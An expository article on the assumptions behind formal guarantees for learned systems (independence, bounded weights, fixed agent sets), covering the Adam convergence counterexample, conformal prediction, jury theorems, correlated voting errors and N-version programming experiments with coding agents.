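# Formal guarantees for learned systems and the assumptions of independence, bounded weights and fixed populations

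## What a formal guarantee promises and how its assumptions fail

A formal guarantee is a theorem about how a system will behave. Researchers in machine learning and control engineering prove such theorems about neural networks, controllers that adjust themselves while they run, and groups of communicating agents. Nearly all of these theorems are conditional guarantees, meaning that the system has a certain property if certain assumptions hold. Three assumptions recur in the literature, and working systems can violate all of them: that errors or data are independent, that a network's weights stay within a known bound, and that the set of agents does not change.

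The if-then form is easiest to see in neural network verification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the standard task as deciding whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x, where f is the network, P is a condition on its inputs and Q is a condition on its outputs. A typical property, from the ACAS Xu benchmark for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, is that if an intruder aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict".

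A safety guarantee rules out a bad event altogether. A convergence guarantee concerns where a process ends up, for example that training settles on good weights, a controller's error shrinks towards zero, or agents come to agree. A reliability guarantee quantifies how likely failure is. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions.

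### Independence and the conditions near it

Two events are independent when learning that one occurred leaves the probability of the other unchanged. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Theorems about data usually require the data points to be independent and also to come from the same distribution, a condition called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Data can be independent without being identically distributed, as when a sensor gives independent readings but its noise grows year by year.

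Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d. and requires only that reordering the data does not change its joint probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example with two bits. The pairs 00 and 11 each have probability 1/8, and the pairs 01 and 10 each have probability 3/8. Swapping the bits does not change these probabilities, so the pair is exchangeable, and each bit is 1 with probability 1/2. But the bits are dependent, because the second is 1 with probability 3/4 when the first is 0. Cards dealt without replacement are a more familiar example. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, and the members of an exchangeable sequence are always identically distributed, but neither converse holds.

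For infinite sequences, the i.i.d. and exchangeability assumptions are nearly equivalent. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had picked a coin of unknown bias and then flipped it forever. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) treats the two assumptions as equivalent in this setting. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) points out that no test on a single data sequence can tell i.i.d. data from exchangeable data.

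Another mistake in reliability work is to confuse unconditional independence with independence conditional on the input. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) separates the two. If programs A and B fail on input x with probabilities a(x) and b(x), conditional independence means that, for every x, both fail with probability a(x) × b(x). Unconditional independence means that, on a randomly chosen input, the probability that both fail is the product of their overall failure rates. Conditional independence does not imply unconditional independence. For example, if one input in ten is difficult, and each program fails independently on half of the difficult inputs and none of the easy ones, each fails on 5% of all inputs. Unconditional independence would predict a joint failure on 0.25% of inputs, but the true figure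 is 2.5%, because one program's failure is evidence that the input is difficult and that the other will fail too. The idea goes back to the model of coincident errors in Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 paper, *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*. When both programs have the same probability of failure on each input, the joint failure rate exceeds the product of their overall rates by the variance of that probability across inputs. The excess disappears only if every input is equally difficult. Voting theorems that multiply error rates require unconditional independence.

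### Bounded weights and fixed populations

Under a bounded-weights assumption, the norm of a network's weights, a single number measuring their overall size, never exceeds a known number W: ‖w(t)‖ ≤ W for all t. Bounded outputs do not guarantee bounded weights. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones, multiplying the weights and biases feeding one layer by 1,000 and dividing the weights leaving it by 1,000 makes the weight norm much larger without changing the outputs. Small updates do not guarantee bounded weights either, because steps that shrink like 1/√t have a sum that grows without limit and can carry a weight arbitrarily far. Bounded weights do limit the outputs as long as the inputs are also bounded.

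A fixed set of agents keeps the same members throughout, whereas a fixed number of agents allows one to leave whenever another joins. For example, four sensors might hold the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 and run a protocol to agree on their average, 5. If a newcomer holding 0 replaces the sensor holding 8 before any messages pass, there are still four sensors, but the average is now 3. A proof that relies on the sum of the values staying constant therefore needs a fixed set, but a fixed number may be enough for a proof that only uses how many votes make a majority.

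### A wrong proof: the case of Adam

A formal guarantee can fail in three ways. The proof may contain an error, the proof may be sound but rest on a false assumption, or the theorem may hold but concern a property nobody needed. Errors do occur in published proofs, and the best-known case in machine learning concerns Adam, the default algorithm for training neural networks.

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients (the slopes of the loss) and a running average v of their squares. At step t it changes the weight by −α·m/√v, where α is a step size that shrinks like 1/√t in the theory. Two settings, β1 and β2, control how slowly older gradients lose their influence on m and v. In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) analysed the algorithm in a setting where the optimiser repeatedly picks a point and then receives a loss function. Regret is the optimiser's total loss minus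 the total loss of the best single point in hindsight. Their theorem assumed convex losses, bounded gradients and a bounded distance between any two points that Adam reaches, which amounts to assuming bounded weights. They concluded that average regret falls to zero like 1/√T over T steps.

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first presented in 2018) gives a counterexample with a single weight x confined to the interval from −1 to 1. The losses cycle through Cx, −x and −x, with C greater than 2. They add up to (C − 2)x over each cycle, so the best point is −1. With β1 = 0 and β2 = 1/(1 + C²), Adam goes to +1, the worst point in the interval.

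When C = 3, β2 is 0.1. Once the running average has settled, √v is about 2.86 at the step with slope 3, then 1.31 and 1.04 at the next two steps. In units of the step size, Adam moves x by −3/2.86 ≈ −1.05, then +1/1.31 ≈ +0.76, then +1/1.04 ≈ +0.97, so each cycle leaves x about 0.68 step sizes further in the wrong direction. This happens because the large gradient inflates the √v that it is divided by, and only a tenth of its contribution to the running average remains at the next step.

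The losses here are linear and hence convex, no gradient exceeds C, and no two points in the interval are more than 2 apart. The only addition to Kingma and Ba's algorithm is a projection that puts x back at the edge whenever a step would take it outside the interval. This maintains the bounded-distance assumption, which would fail if x could drift away. All the assumptions therefore hold, but the conclusion is false. Reddi and colleagues traced the error to a step in the proof where Kingma and Ba assumed that √v/α never decreases, which means that Adam's effective learning rate never rises. That is true of plain gradient descent, but in the example above √v falls by more than half in a single step.

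Reddi and colleagues proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v seen so far, so the effective rate cannot rise. Its proof also had a gap. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that it treated hyperparameters as equal when they were not, and supplied a new proof. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, proved that Adam can fail for every fixed pair of β1 and β2 below 1, even with slopes never larger than 3, and that its relatives AdamW and Muon can fail too. The failure does not depend on the repeating pattern, since Adam still fails when the losses are independent draws from one distribution.

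Developers trained GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 successfully with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, which are within the range where the 2018 result showed that Adam can fail (β1 < √β2). *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the order in which the settings and the problem are chosen. The 2018 construction fixes β1 and β2 first, then picks a problem on which Adam fails with those settings, whereas practitioners start with a problem and tune the settings to it. The original theorem was false, but Zhang and colleagues prove a different one for a fixed problem. If β2 exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem and β1 stays below √β2, Adam approaches points where the gradient vanishes, or a neighbourhood of such points. If β2 is too small, Adam can diverge to infinity.

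### When the proof is sound

A proof of "if A, then G" is logically equivalent to a proof of "not A, or G". *Being correct is not enough* (2021) notes that, for specifications of this form, a violated assumption leaves no information about whether the guarantee holds. The assumptions are sufficient for G, but usually nobody has proved them necessary, so G may still hold without them.

A method can still work when the assumptions of its guarantee fail, as Adam did. The losses of multi-layer neural networks are not convex, so the 2014 theorem would not have covered them even with a correct proof. Kingma and Ba acknowledged this and reported that Adam often outperformed other methods on such problems. A failure of independence can even help. Littlewood and colleagues show that if one fault-finding procedure is strong exactly where another is weak, the two together miss fewer faults than independent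 procedures would. But a method can also fail when an assumption does. In the Rohrs counterexample from adaptive control, a controller with a stability proof became unstable once the machine had dynamics that the proof left out. Either outcome is logically possible when an assumption fails, so predicting which to expect requires another theorem or a measurement.

The guarantee can also be true but useless. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) studies software that automatically builds a system from an "assumptions → guarantees" specification. It compares the system to a coach who promises to win provided that no player gets hurt, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player. In the technical version, the system must grant every request, on the assumption that requests keep coming but nobody repeats one before a grant. A system that never grants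 anything satisfies this specification, because the assumption cannot hold without grants. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) identifies the same problem with any assumption that is false or that the system can falsify.

For neural networks, the mismatch tends to be harder to notice. A common robustness property requires that small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output, and a network that gives the same output for every input fully satisfies it. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two further gaps. Specifications usually cover only small regions around known data points, and the proof often concerns an idealised network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed one uses rounded arithmetic.

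### Gradual and sudden loss

Some guarantees weaken in proportion to how far an assumption is violated. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) requires that a small violation of the assumptions lead to only a small violation of the guarantee. Ordinary "if A, then G" specifications do not meet this requirement. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system that must work while fewer than 100 planes are arriving at once. When the 101st arrives, the specification permits the system to stop serving all of them, although ignoring one plane or responding a little late would be better.

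Conformal prediction has a theorem of the gradual kind. The method puts an interval around a model's prediction and, if the data are exchangeable, guarantees that the interval contains the true answer with a chosen probability, say 90%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound how far coverage can fall below that level. In the unweighted case,

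shortfall ≤ (1/(n+1)) × Σ d(Z, Zⁱ),

where the sum runs over the n calibration points, Z is the data sequence, Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new point and the i-th point swapped, and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For exchangeable data a swap changes nothing and the bound is zero. If the data are independent but drifting, and each old point's distribution lies within 0.02 of the new point's, each term is at most 0.0396, so a 90% interval still covers at least 86% of the time. The difficulty is that someone has to know the 0.02.

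*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an alarm that monitors a forecasting model's errors for harmful changes. If the error scores are exchangeable, a classical result called Ville's inequality caps the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitor runs. At a 5% cap, 60 runs should produce at most 3 false alarms on average, and the experiment produced 2 or 3 when every forecast used fresh data. When the forecasts overlapped, as they do when a model looks 96 steps ahead at every step, consecutive targets shared 95 of their 96 values, and the alarm went off in 58 or 59 of the 60 runs with nothing wrong. The experiment tested only no overlap and almost complete overlap, so it does not show how much overlap it takes for the cap to fail. This failure is dangerous because Ville's inequality contains no term for data that are only nearly exchangeable, and a user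 cannot tell from the theorem itself that the cap no longer holds.

### Assumptions to enforce, to test and to argue for

The practical effect of a false assumption depends partly on whether anyone would notice that it is false. A designer can enforce some assumptions. A projection keeps weights inside a chosen region, and GPT-3's developers clipped the norm of the gradient at 1.0, which guarantees bounded gradients. Han and colleagues restored the false-alarm cap by spacing forecasts 96 steps apart, at least for a scorer that knew the true parameters. Randomly sampling training data with replacement makes the draws independent, though Zhang and colleagues note that practitioners more often shuffle the data and work through it, which gives an exchangeable order without independence. Occasionally a mathematician can remove an assumption by proving it. *Uniform a priori bounds and error analysis*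 (2026) derives a bound on the size of Adam's parameters. The proof first limits the loss, then uses the fact that, in the problems it treats, a limited loss keeps the parameters close to a reference point.

Other assumptions can be tested while the system runs. *WATCH* (2025) describes a test of exchangeability as a series of bets against it, with an alarm once the accumulated winnings pass a threshold. The absence of an alarm does not prove that the data are exchangeable, and alarms need careful interpretation. The monitor in the overlapping-forecast experiment was a test of this type, and its alarms were valid evidence against exchangeability but misleading as evidence of harm.

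People can only argue for the remaining assumptions. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system meeting the one-in-a-billion target would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Tests therefore cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at such rates, and Butler and Finelli judged the subjective arguments for independence too weak to treat it as an axiom.

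The same assumption can fall into different classes depending on the system. An engineer can clip the weights that a controller is learning, but many neural control proofs also require a bound on the ideal weights, the unknown values that would make the network best approximate the true dynamics, and nobody can clip or measure those. A warehouse operator can fix which robots take part in a protocol, but nobody can fix the participants on a network that anyone may join.

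## Voting and redundancy: what independence proves and what correlation removes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that the majority of a large enough jury is almost always right, even if each judge is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, provided that the judges err independently. Engineers rely on this reasoning when they let several computers vote on the same calculation, and so do developers who ask many language models the same question and take the majority answer.

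The modern statement, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), concerns N people voting between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Each voter is correct with the same probability p, which is above 1/2, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is correct then rises as N increases through the odd numbers, and it approaches 1. With p = 0.8, a single voter is wrong 20% of the time, while a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time with three voters, 5.8% with five and 2.0% with nine.

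### Where the proof uses independence

Suppose two voters join a group of odd size that decides by majority, and each voter is independently correct with probability p. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the original margin was one vote. If the correct side was one vote behind, it now wins if both newcomers are correct, which has probability p². If it was one vote ahead, it now loses if both are wrong, which has probability (1−p)². After weighting by how often each margin occurs, the newcomers correct a wrong outcome p/(1−p) times as often as they overturn a correct one, or four times as often when p = 0.8. The larger group is therefore more likely to be correct whenever p > 1/2.

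The proof assumes independence when it uses p², which gives the newcomers the same chance of being correct after a near-tie as at any other time. But a near-tie may be a sign that the question is difficult, and on difficult questions the newcomers may be wrong more often than right.

Proving that accuracy approaches 1 requires a different argument, the law of large numbers. The share of correct votes has mean p, and for independent voters its variance is p(1−p)/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. Chebyshev's inequality then caps the probability of a wrong majority at this variance divided by (p − 1/2)². For p = 0.8 the cap is about 1.78/N, or 1.8% with 101 voters. This step needs only uncorrelated votes, because the variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances whenever the covariances are zero. Full independence gives a much tighter bound. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent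 Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which caps the error probability at exp(−2N(p − 1/2)²), or about one in 79 million for the same p and 101 voters.

A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it does not make the votes independent because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, common causes still correlate them. Jurors hear the same witnesses, share a language and its concepts, and sit in the same hot room. If one juror is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

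### The effective number of votes

Write each vote as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so that its variance is p(1−p). If every pair of voters has the same error correlation ρ, each pair has covariance ρp(1−p). The average of N votes contains N variances and N(N−1) covariances, all divided by N²:

Var(average) = [N·p(1−p) + N(N−1)·ρp(1−p)] / N² = p(1−p)/N × (1 + (N−1)ρ).

With ρ = 0 this is the variance in Condorcet's setting. With positive ρ it is larger by the factor 1 + (N−1)ρ. The effective number of votes is the number M of independent voters whose average would have the same variance. Setting p(1−p)/M equal to the expression above gives

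M = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ).

The denominator equals Nρ + (1−ρ), which is at least Nρ, so M cannot exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, nine voters are equivalent to five independent ones, a hundred to 9.2, a thousand to 9.9, and no number of voters to more than ten. The variance never falls below ρp(1−p), so Chebyshev's bound on the error no longer shrinks to zero, and this proof of near-infallibility fails.

Correlation also changes which voters to choose. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proved that if models err independently and each is right more often than not, the best group of k models is the k most accurate. When errors are correlated, a weaker model that fails on different questions can help the group more than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes as the rest.

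### Nine voters with a shared failure

Take nine voters who are each wrong 20% of the time. If they are independent, the majority is wrong when at least five of them are:

Σ C(9,k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ for k from 5 to 9 ≈ 1.96%,

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of nine.

Now suppose that on 10% of inputs a shared fault makes all nine voters fail, and on the other 90% each voter errs independently with probability 1/9. Each voter is still wrong 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20% of the time, so testing the voters one by one would not reveal the difference.

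Any two voters are now both wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 11.1% of inputs, where independence would give 4%. The correlation is the excess over independence divided by the variance of one vote, (0.111 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.44. The effective number of votes is therefore 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2, and adding more such voters could not raise it above 2.25.

On the ordinary inputs, five or more of the nine are wrong 0.145% of the time. The majority's total error rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00145, or about 10.1%.

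| | Independent | Shared failure on 10% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One voter wrong | 20% | 20% |
| A given pair both wrong | 4% | 11.1% |
| Pairwise error correlation ρ | 0 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of votes | 9 | 2.0 |
| Majority wrong | 1.96% | 10.1% |
| All nine wrong | 0.00005% | 10.0% |
| A unanimous verdict is wrong | 0.0004% | 24.3% |

Voting still halves the error here, but almost all of the remaining error comes from the shared failure, which adding voters cannot remove. The effective number of votes describes the variance of the average and does not directly determine accuracy. For example, two independent voters who break ties with a coin flip are wrong 20% of the time, as often as one voter. The nine correlated voters do about as well as three independent ones.

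The last row of the table matters to anyone who treats agreement as evidence. When voters are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 262,000 times. With the shared failure, it is wrong almost one time in four. Split verdicts are then wrong only 0.2% of the time, because the shared failure always produces unanimity.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, studied which verdicts a designer should double-check when only some can be checked. In their simulation, nine workers each err 20% of the time in ordinary cases, and a shared failure raises that rate in one case out of ten. The checker is wrong 2% of the time and looks at roughly a quarter of cases. When workers err 80% of the time during a shared failure, checking the closest votes leaves 7.9% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.1% for checking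 at random. When they err 90% of the time, checking the closest votes leaves 10.0% wrong, compared with 9.4% for checking at random. The best policy in that case checks unanimous verdicts first and leaves 6.7% wrong. To choose between the policies, the designer has to know how severe the shared failures are, which can't be determined from the vote counts alone.

### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

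For two voters, the error rates and ρ determine how often both are wrong. For three or more they do not. Here are two groups of three voters, with the number of wrong voters on each of 100 inputs:

| Wrong voters | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 inputs | 48 inputs |
| Exactly one | 36 | 48 |
| Exactly two | 12 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 4 |

If the errors rotate evenly among the voters, every voter in both groups is wrong on 20 of the 100 inputs and every pair is wrong together on 4. Independence predicts the same overlap, so ρ = 0 for every pair. But the three voters in Group A are never all wrong at once, while those in Group B are all wrong on 4% of inputs. Fully independent voters would all be wrong on 0.8%.

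Individual and pairwise error rates don't determine the co-failure rate because they leave some probabilities free. Three voters can be right or wrong in eight combinations, whose probabilities must add up to 1. The three error rates and three pairwise rates add six constraints, which leaves one number free, and the co-failure rate can vary with it. For nine voters, 466 numbers remain free. Chen (2026) proves the general result in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* with a similar pair of groups, whose members are wrong half the time, and extends it to larger groups by adding independent voters.

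The majority is wrong on 12% of inputs in Group A and only 4% in Group B, although the pairwise figures are the same. Group B is therefore the better group for majority voting, even though all three of its voters sometimes fail together. Each of these failures accounts for three pairwise coincidences but only one lost input. In Group A, the same coincidences occur on separate inputs, and each of those inputs is lost by two votes to one.

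When voters' errors are correlated, adding more voters may not eliminate the group's error. Turkmen and colleagues model this correlation with a Gaussian copula. Each voter has a hidden score, the sum of a part shared by all voters and a private part, both normally distributed, and errs when the score falls below a threshold. The researchers prove that if any two voters' scores have correlation r and each voter errs with probability ε, even the best rule for combining unlimited votes is wrong with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√r), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

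To match the nine-voter example, with 20% individual errors and 11.1% joint errors, r must be about 0.69, and the formula then gives a majority error of about 15.5%. The co-failure rate, at which all voters are wrong together, falls to zero in this model as voters join, because in a large enough group individual variation almost always leads at least one voter to the right answer. In the shared-failure model, the majority error and the co-failure rate both settle at 10%. Pairwise data cannot distinguish the two models because both produce the same individual and joint error rates.

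In *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, Eckhardt and Lee raised a related objection to an earlier model that added a correlation factor to the failure rates of redundant programs. They doubted that one number could capture a tendency to fail together that probably varies from input to input.

### The ceiling on choosing among answers

Many ways of combining models return one member's answer. A router picks a model for each question, a cascade tries a cheap model first and passes hard questions to an expensive one, and a vote returns the most common answer. Chen shows that the accuracy of any such rule cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the co-failure rate, the fraction of inputs on which every member is wrong. On those inputs, the rule has no correct answer to return.

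A perfect selector, which always finds a correct answer when one exists, reaches this ceiling. Its gain over the best single member equals the probability that the best member is wrong, minus β. In the shared-failure example, the gain is 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points, and majority voting achieves nearly all of it. However, a low co-failure rate does not guarantee an accurate majority vote. Majority voting reaches Group B's ceiling of 96%, but it reaches only 88% in Group A, where the ceiling is 100%.

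Better selection can recover part of such a gap. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) merged the written reasoning of several agents into a tree and had a model compare the evidence where the agents diverged. Majority voting fails every case where the majority is wrong but a minority is right. Their method recovered 65% of those cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 82% on AMC mathematics competition problems. It cannot help when no agent found the right answer.

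The ceiling does not apply to a rule that can return an answer no member gave, such as a model that writes a fresh solution after reading the others. In a yes-or-no vote, even a crude rule of this kind could exceed it. If the example had 19 voters instead of nine, with the same shared failure, a unanimous verdict would be wrong more often than right. A designer who knew this could improve accuracy by reversing every unanimous vote, but few designers would know the failure rates well enough to try.

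Unlike ρ, the co-failure rate β gives a bound that a buyer can use before building anything. Chen grades every member on a sample of questions, counts the questions that all of them missed, and computes a lower confidence limit for β. If all members missed 10 of 100 questions, then with 97.5% confidence β is at least 4.9% and no selection rule would exceed 95.1% accuracy. The calculation assumes that the test questions are drawn independently from those the system will receive in use. The tester has more control over this than over whether the models' errors are independent, which the calculation does not assume.

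### Why separately written versions fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. The teams work apart in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The Eckhardt–Lee model shows why their mistakes can still coincide, even if the teams never communicate and share no faulty document.

The model starts with a population of programmers who could have written the software. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of them whose program would fail on x. The project draws N programmers at random, and inputs arrive according to a fixed usage distribution. On a given input the versions fail independently, each with probability θ(x), because the draws were independent. So the probability that the majority fails is

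the average over inputs x of Σ C(N,k) × θ(x)ᵏ × (1−θ(x))ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k from (N+1)/2 to N.

The formula that assumes independent failures replaces θ(x) with the overall failure rate and skips the averaging. This is justified only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 60% of programmers would get a difficult tenth of the inputs wrong, and 5% would get the rest wrong. A single version then fails on 10.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five versions would fail on about 1.0% of inputs, but under these assumptions it fails on 6.9%. Adding versions does not always help, since the failure rate is 7.1% for three versions, 6.9% for five and 7.1% for seven, and it rises towards 10% as more are added. Extra versions correct errors on the easy inputs, but most programmers get the difficult ones wrong, so a larger vote is more likely to be wrong there. Eckhardt and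 Lee (1985) therefore gave a condition under which several versions are a better strategy than one.

The same mathematics covers repeated samples from a single language model. Fortuna and Bertalanič treat such samples as independent once the question is fixed. The correlation between them, ρ, then equals the variance of the model's success probability across questions, divided by p(1−p), where p is its average accuracy. Here ρ measures how much the questions vary in difficulty for the model, so samples can be correlated without influencing one another. For yes-or-no questions, voting can change accuracy by at most 2p(1−p)(1−ρ), regardless of the number of samples.

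Some jury theorems still hold under this kind of dependence. One version requires votes to be independent only once their common causes are fixed, and requires voters to be right more often than not whatever those causes are. Its conclusion is as strong as Condorcet's, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between the two requirements. The votes are plausibly independent only if the list of fixed circumstances is long, covering all the evidence and everything else the voters share. But a longer list is more likely to include misleading circumstances in which most voters are wrong.

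Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who call the independence premise "notoriously violated", proved a theorem with a weaker requirement on competence. Across circumstances, voters' probability of being correct must equal 1/2 + e at least as often as it equals 1/2 − e, for every e > 0. Larger groups are then at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their accuracy converges to the probability that circumstances make voters more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the probability that circumstances make both equally likely. This limit is below 1 unless voters are more likely to be right than wrong in all circumstances.

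The programming example violates their condition because competence is 0.4 on a tenth of the inputs and no inputs have competence 0.6 to offset them. This is why adding versions beyond five made the system worse.

### Deliberately different methods

The Eckhardt–Lee model draws every version from one population, so all versions find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered teams that must use different methods, for example different languages or algorithms. Each method then has its own difficulty function. If these are a(x) and b(x), the probability that one version of each kind fails on a random input is

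average of a(x)b(x) = (average of a) × (average of b) + Cov(a, b).

When both programs are produced by the same method, the covariance is the variance in difficulty, which cannot be negative. It can be negative when the methods differ, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that method A fails on 9% of inputs of one type and 1% of another, method B does the reverse, and the two types are equally common. Every version then fails on 5% of inputs overall. Two versions built with the same method fail together on 0.41% of inputs, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. A version built with A and a version built with B fail together on only 0.09%. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extended the argument to hardware, where the conditions in which components operate correspond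 to difficult inputs. There too, forced diversity can in theory lead to fewer joint failures than independence would.

The gain depends on the methods having different weak points, and using two methods does not ensure this. If the same inputs are difficult for both methods, the covariance is positive and they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller showed that different design decisions make different failure behaviour likely but do not guarantee it.

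They also found an optimal way to allocate methods for certain systems that work as long as any one version does. For a two-out-of-three vote, they found no simple rule that avoids constraints nobody can verify in practice. Part of the difficulty is that a group whose versions never all fail at once can still lose more votes, as groups A and B show. Diversity can also decrease after the software is built. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike in their remaining faults.

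### When wrong answers scatter

Condorcet's theorem concerns two alternatives, so voters who are wrong necessarily agree with each other. Many real questions have many possible wrong answers, and Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that voting can then succeed despite substantial correlation. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong values 10% of the time. In a yes-or-no vote, a large group of voters who are each right 40% of the time would choose the wrong answer. Here the correct answer is four times as likely as any wrong one. With 200 samples, applying a Hoeffding bound to each of the six comparisons puts the chance that any wrong value ties or beats the correct answer below 0.1%.

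The correct answer can win the vote even when most voters are wrong, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. As the number of samples grows, accuracy on a set of questions approaches the proportion for which the correct answer is the most common. On the other questions, extra samples reinforce the error. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that such concentration on one wrong answer was common in the models they tested. Making the samples more varied does not necessarily fix the problem. When they raised the randomness setting of Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation fell and at least one of 30 samples was more likely to be correct, but the accuracy of the vote did not change because the added variety went into wrong answers.

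Scattered errors do not raise the co-failure ceiling, because voting cannot recover the right answer when every voter is wrong. But they can make the failure detectable. If the nine voters in the earlier example all gave different wrong answers to an input, the system would find no majority and could hand the input to a person. Eckhardt and Lee still counted such disagreements as failures, because they had in mind critical functions for which no higher authority could step in quickly enough.

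How much scattering protects the vote also depends on why the voters are wrong. Voters who make separate slips in a long calculation will probably get different numbers, but voters who have all read the same faulty document are likely to repeat its false statement.

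## Do programs and language models fail independently?

The Eckhardt–Lee model explains why separately written programs can fail together, but it takes experiments to measure how often they do. Researchers have run them on student programmers, coding agents and language models. In nearly every experiment, failures coincided more often than they would have if they were independent, though voting sometimes still helped.

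### Programs written to one specification

The classic experiment is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats it with AI agents and keeps most of the design. In the original, 27 students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without communicating. The program takes a set of radar points, checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decides whether to authorise a missile launch. Each version first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more, and counted a failure whenever any of the version's 241 output bits was wrong.

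The statistical test starts from each version's failure rate, pᵢ. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), and a similar formula gives the probability that exactly one fails. Subtracting both probabilities from 1 gives P, the probability that two or more fail together, so a million inputs should produce about 1,000,000 × P coincident failures. The test rejects independence with 99% confidence if the observed count is more than 2.576 standard deviations above this figure.

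Knight and Leveson reported that the programs were individually very reliable, but that more than one program failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. They concluded that any analysis of N-version reliability must include dependent errors. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the hypothesis as concerning one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. The experiment did not test whether several versions are better than one. Its statistical test also can't identify why programs failed together, because the unequal difficulty in the Eckhardt–Lee model would be enough to make it reject independence.

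Ron and colleagues replaced the students with 69 combinations of a coding agent, a model and a programming language. They used five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), 23 models, and three languages (Python, Rust and Pascal). Each combination wrote one program from the original specification, and 48 passed the 200 admission tests. Of the rest, 12 never delivered the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong output.

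On the million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 29 standard deviations above the 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the dependence, because one poor program failed 10,469 times, and its chance overlap with the others accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. The gap was wider within each language. Python, Rust and Pascal each had 419 coincident failures, compared with an expected 24, 5 and 3. In 121 of the 210 pairs among the 21 imperfect programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and most of those pairs combined programs from different agent systems.

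Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program must find the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest enclosing circle has radius 2, while the circle through all three has radius 4.25. A faulty program would report that these points do not fit inside a circle of radius 3. The specification is clear about this, but the calculation is easy to get wrong.

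A smaller group of failures came from ambiguity in the specification, which leaves open whether a program should compare an angle or its complement with a threshold. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different answers under the specification's rule for treating nearly equal numbers as equal. Some of these "failures" are therefore reasonable readings of the specification that differ from the reference program's.

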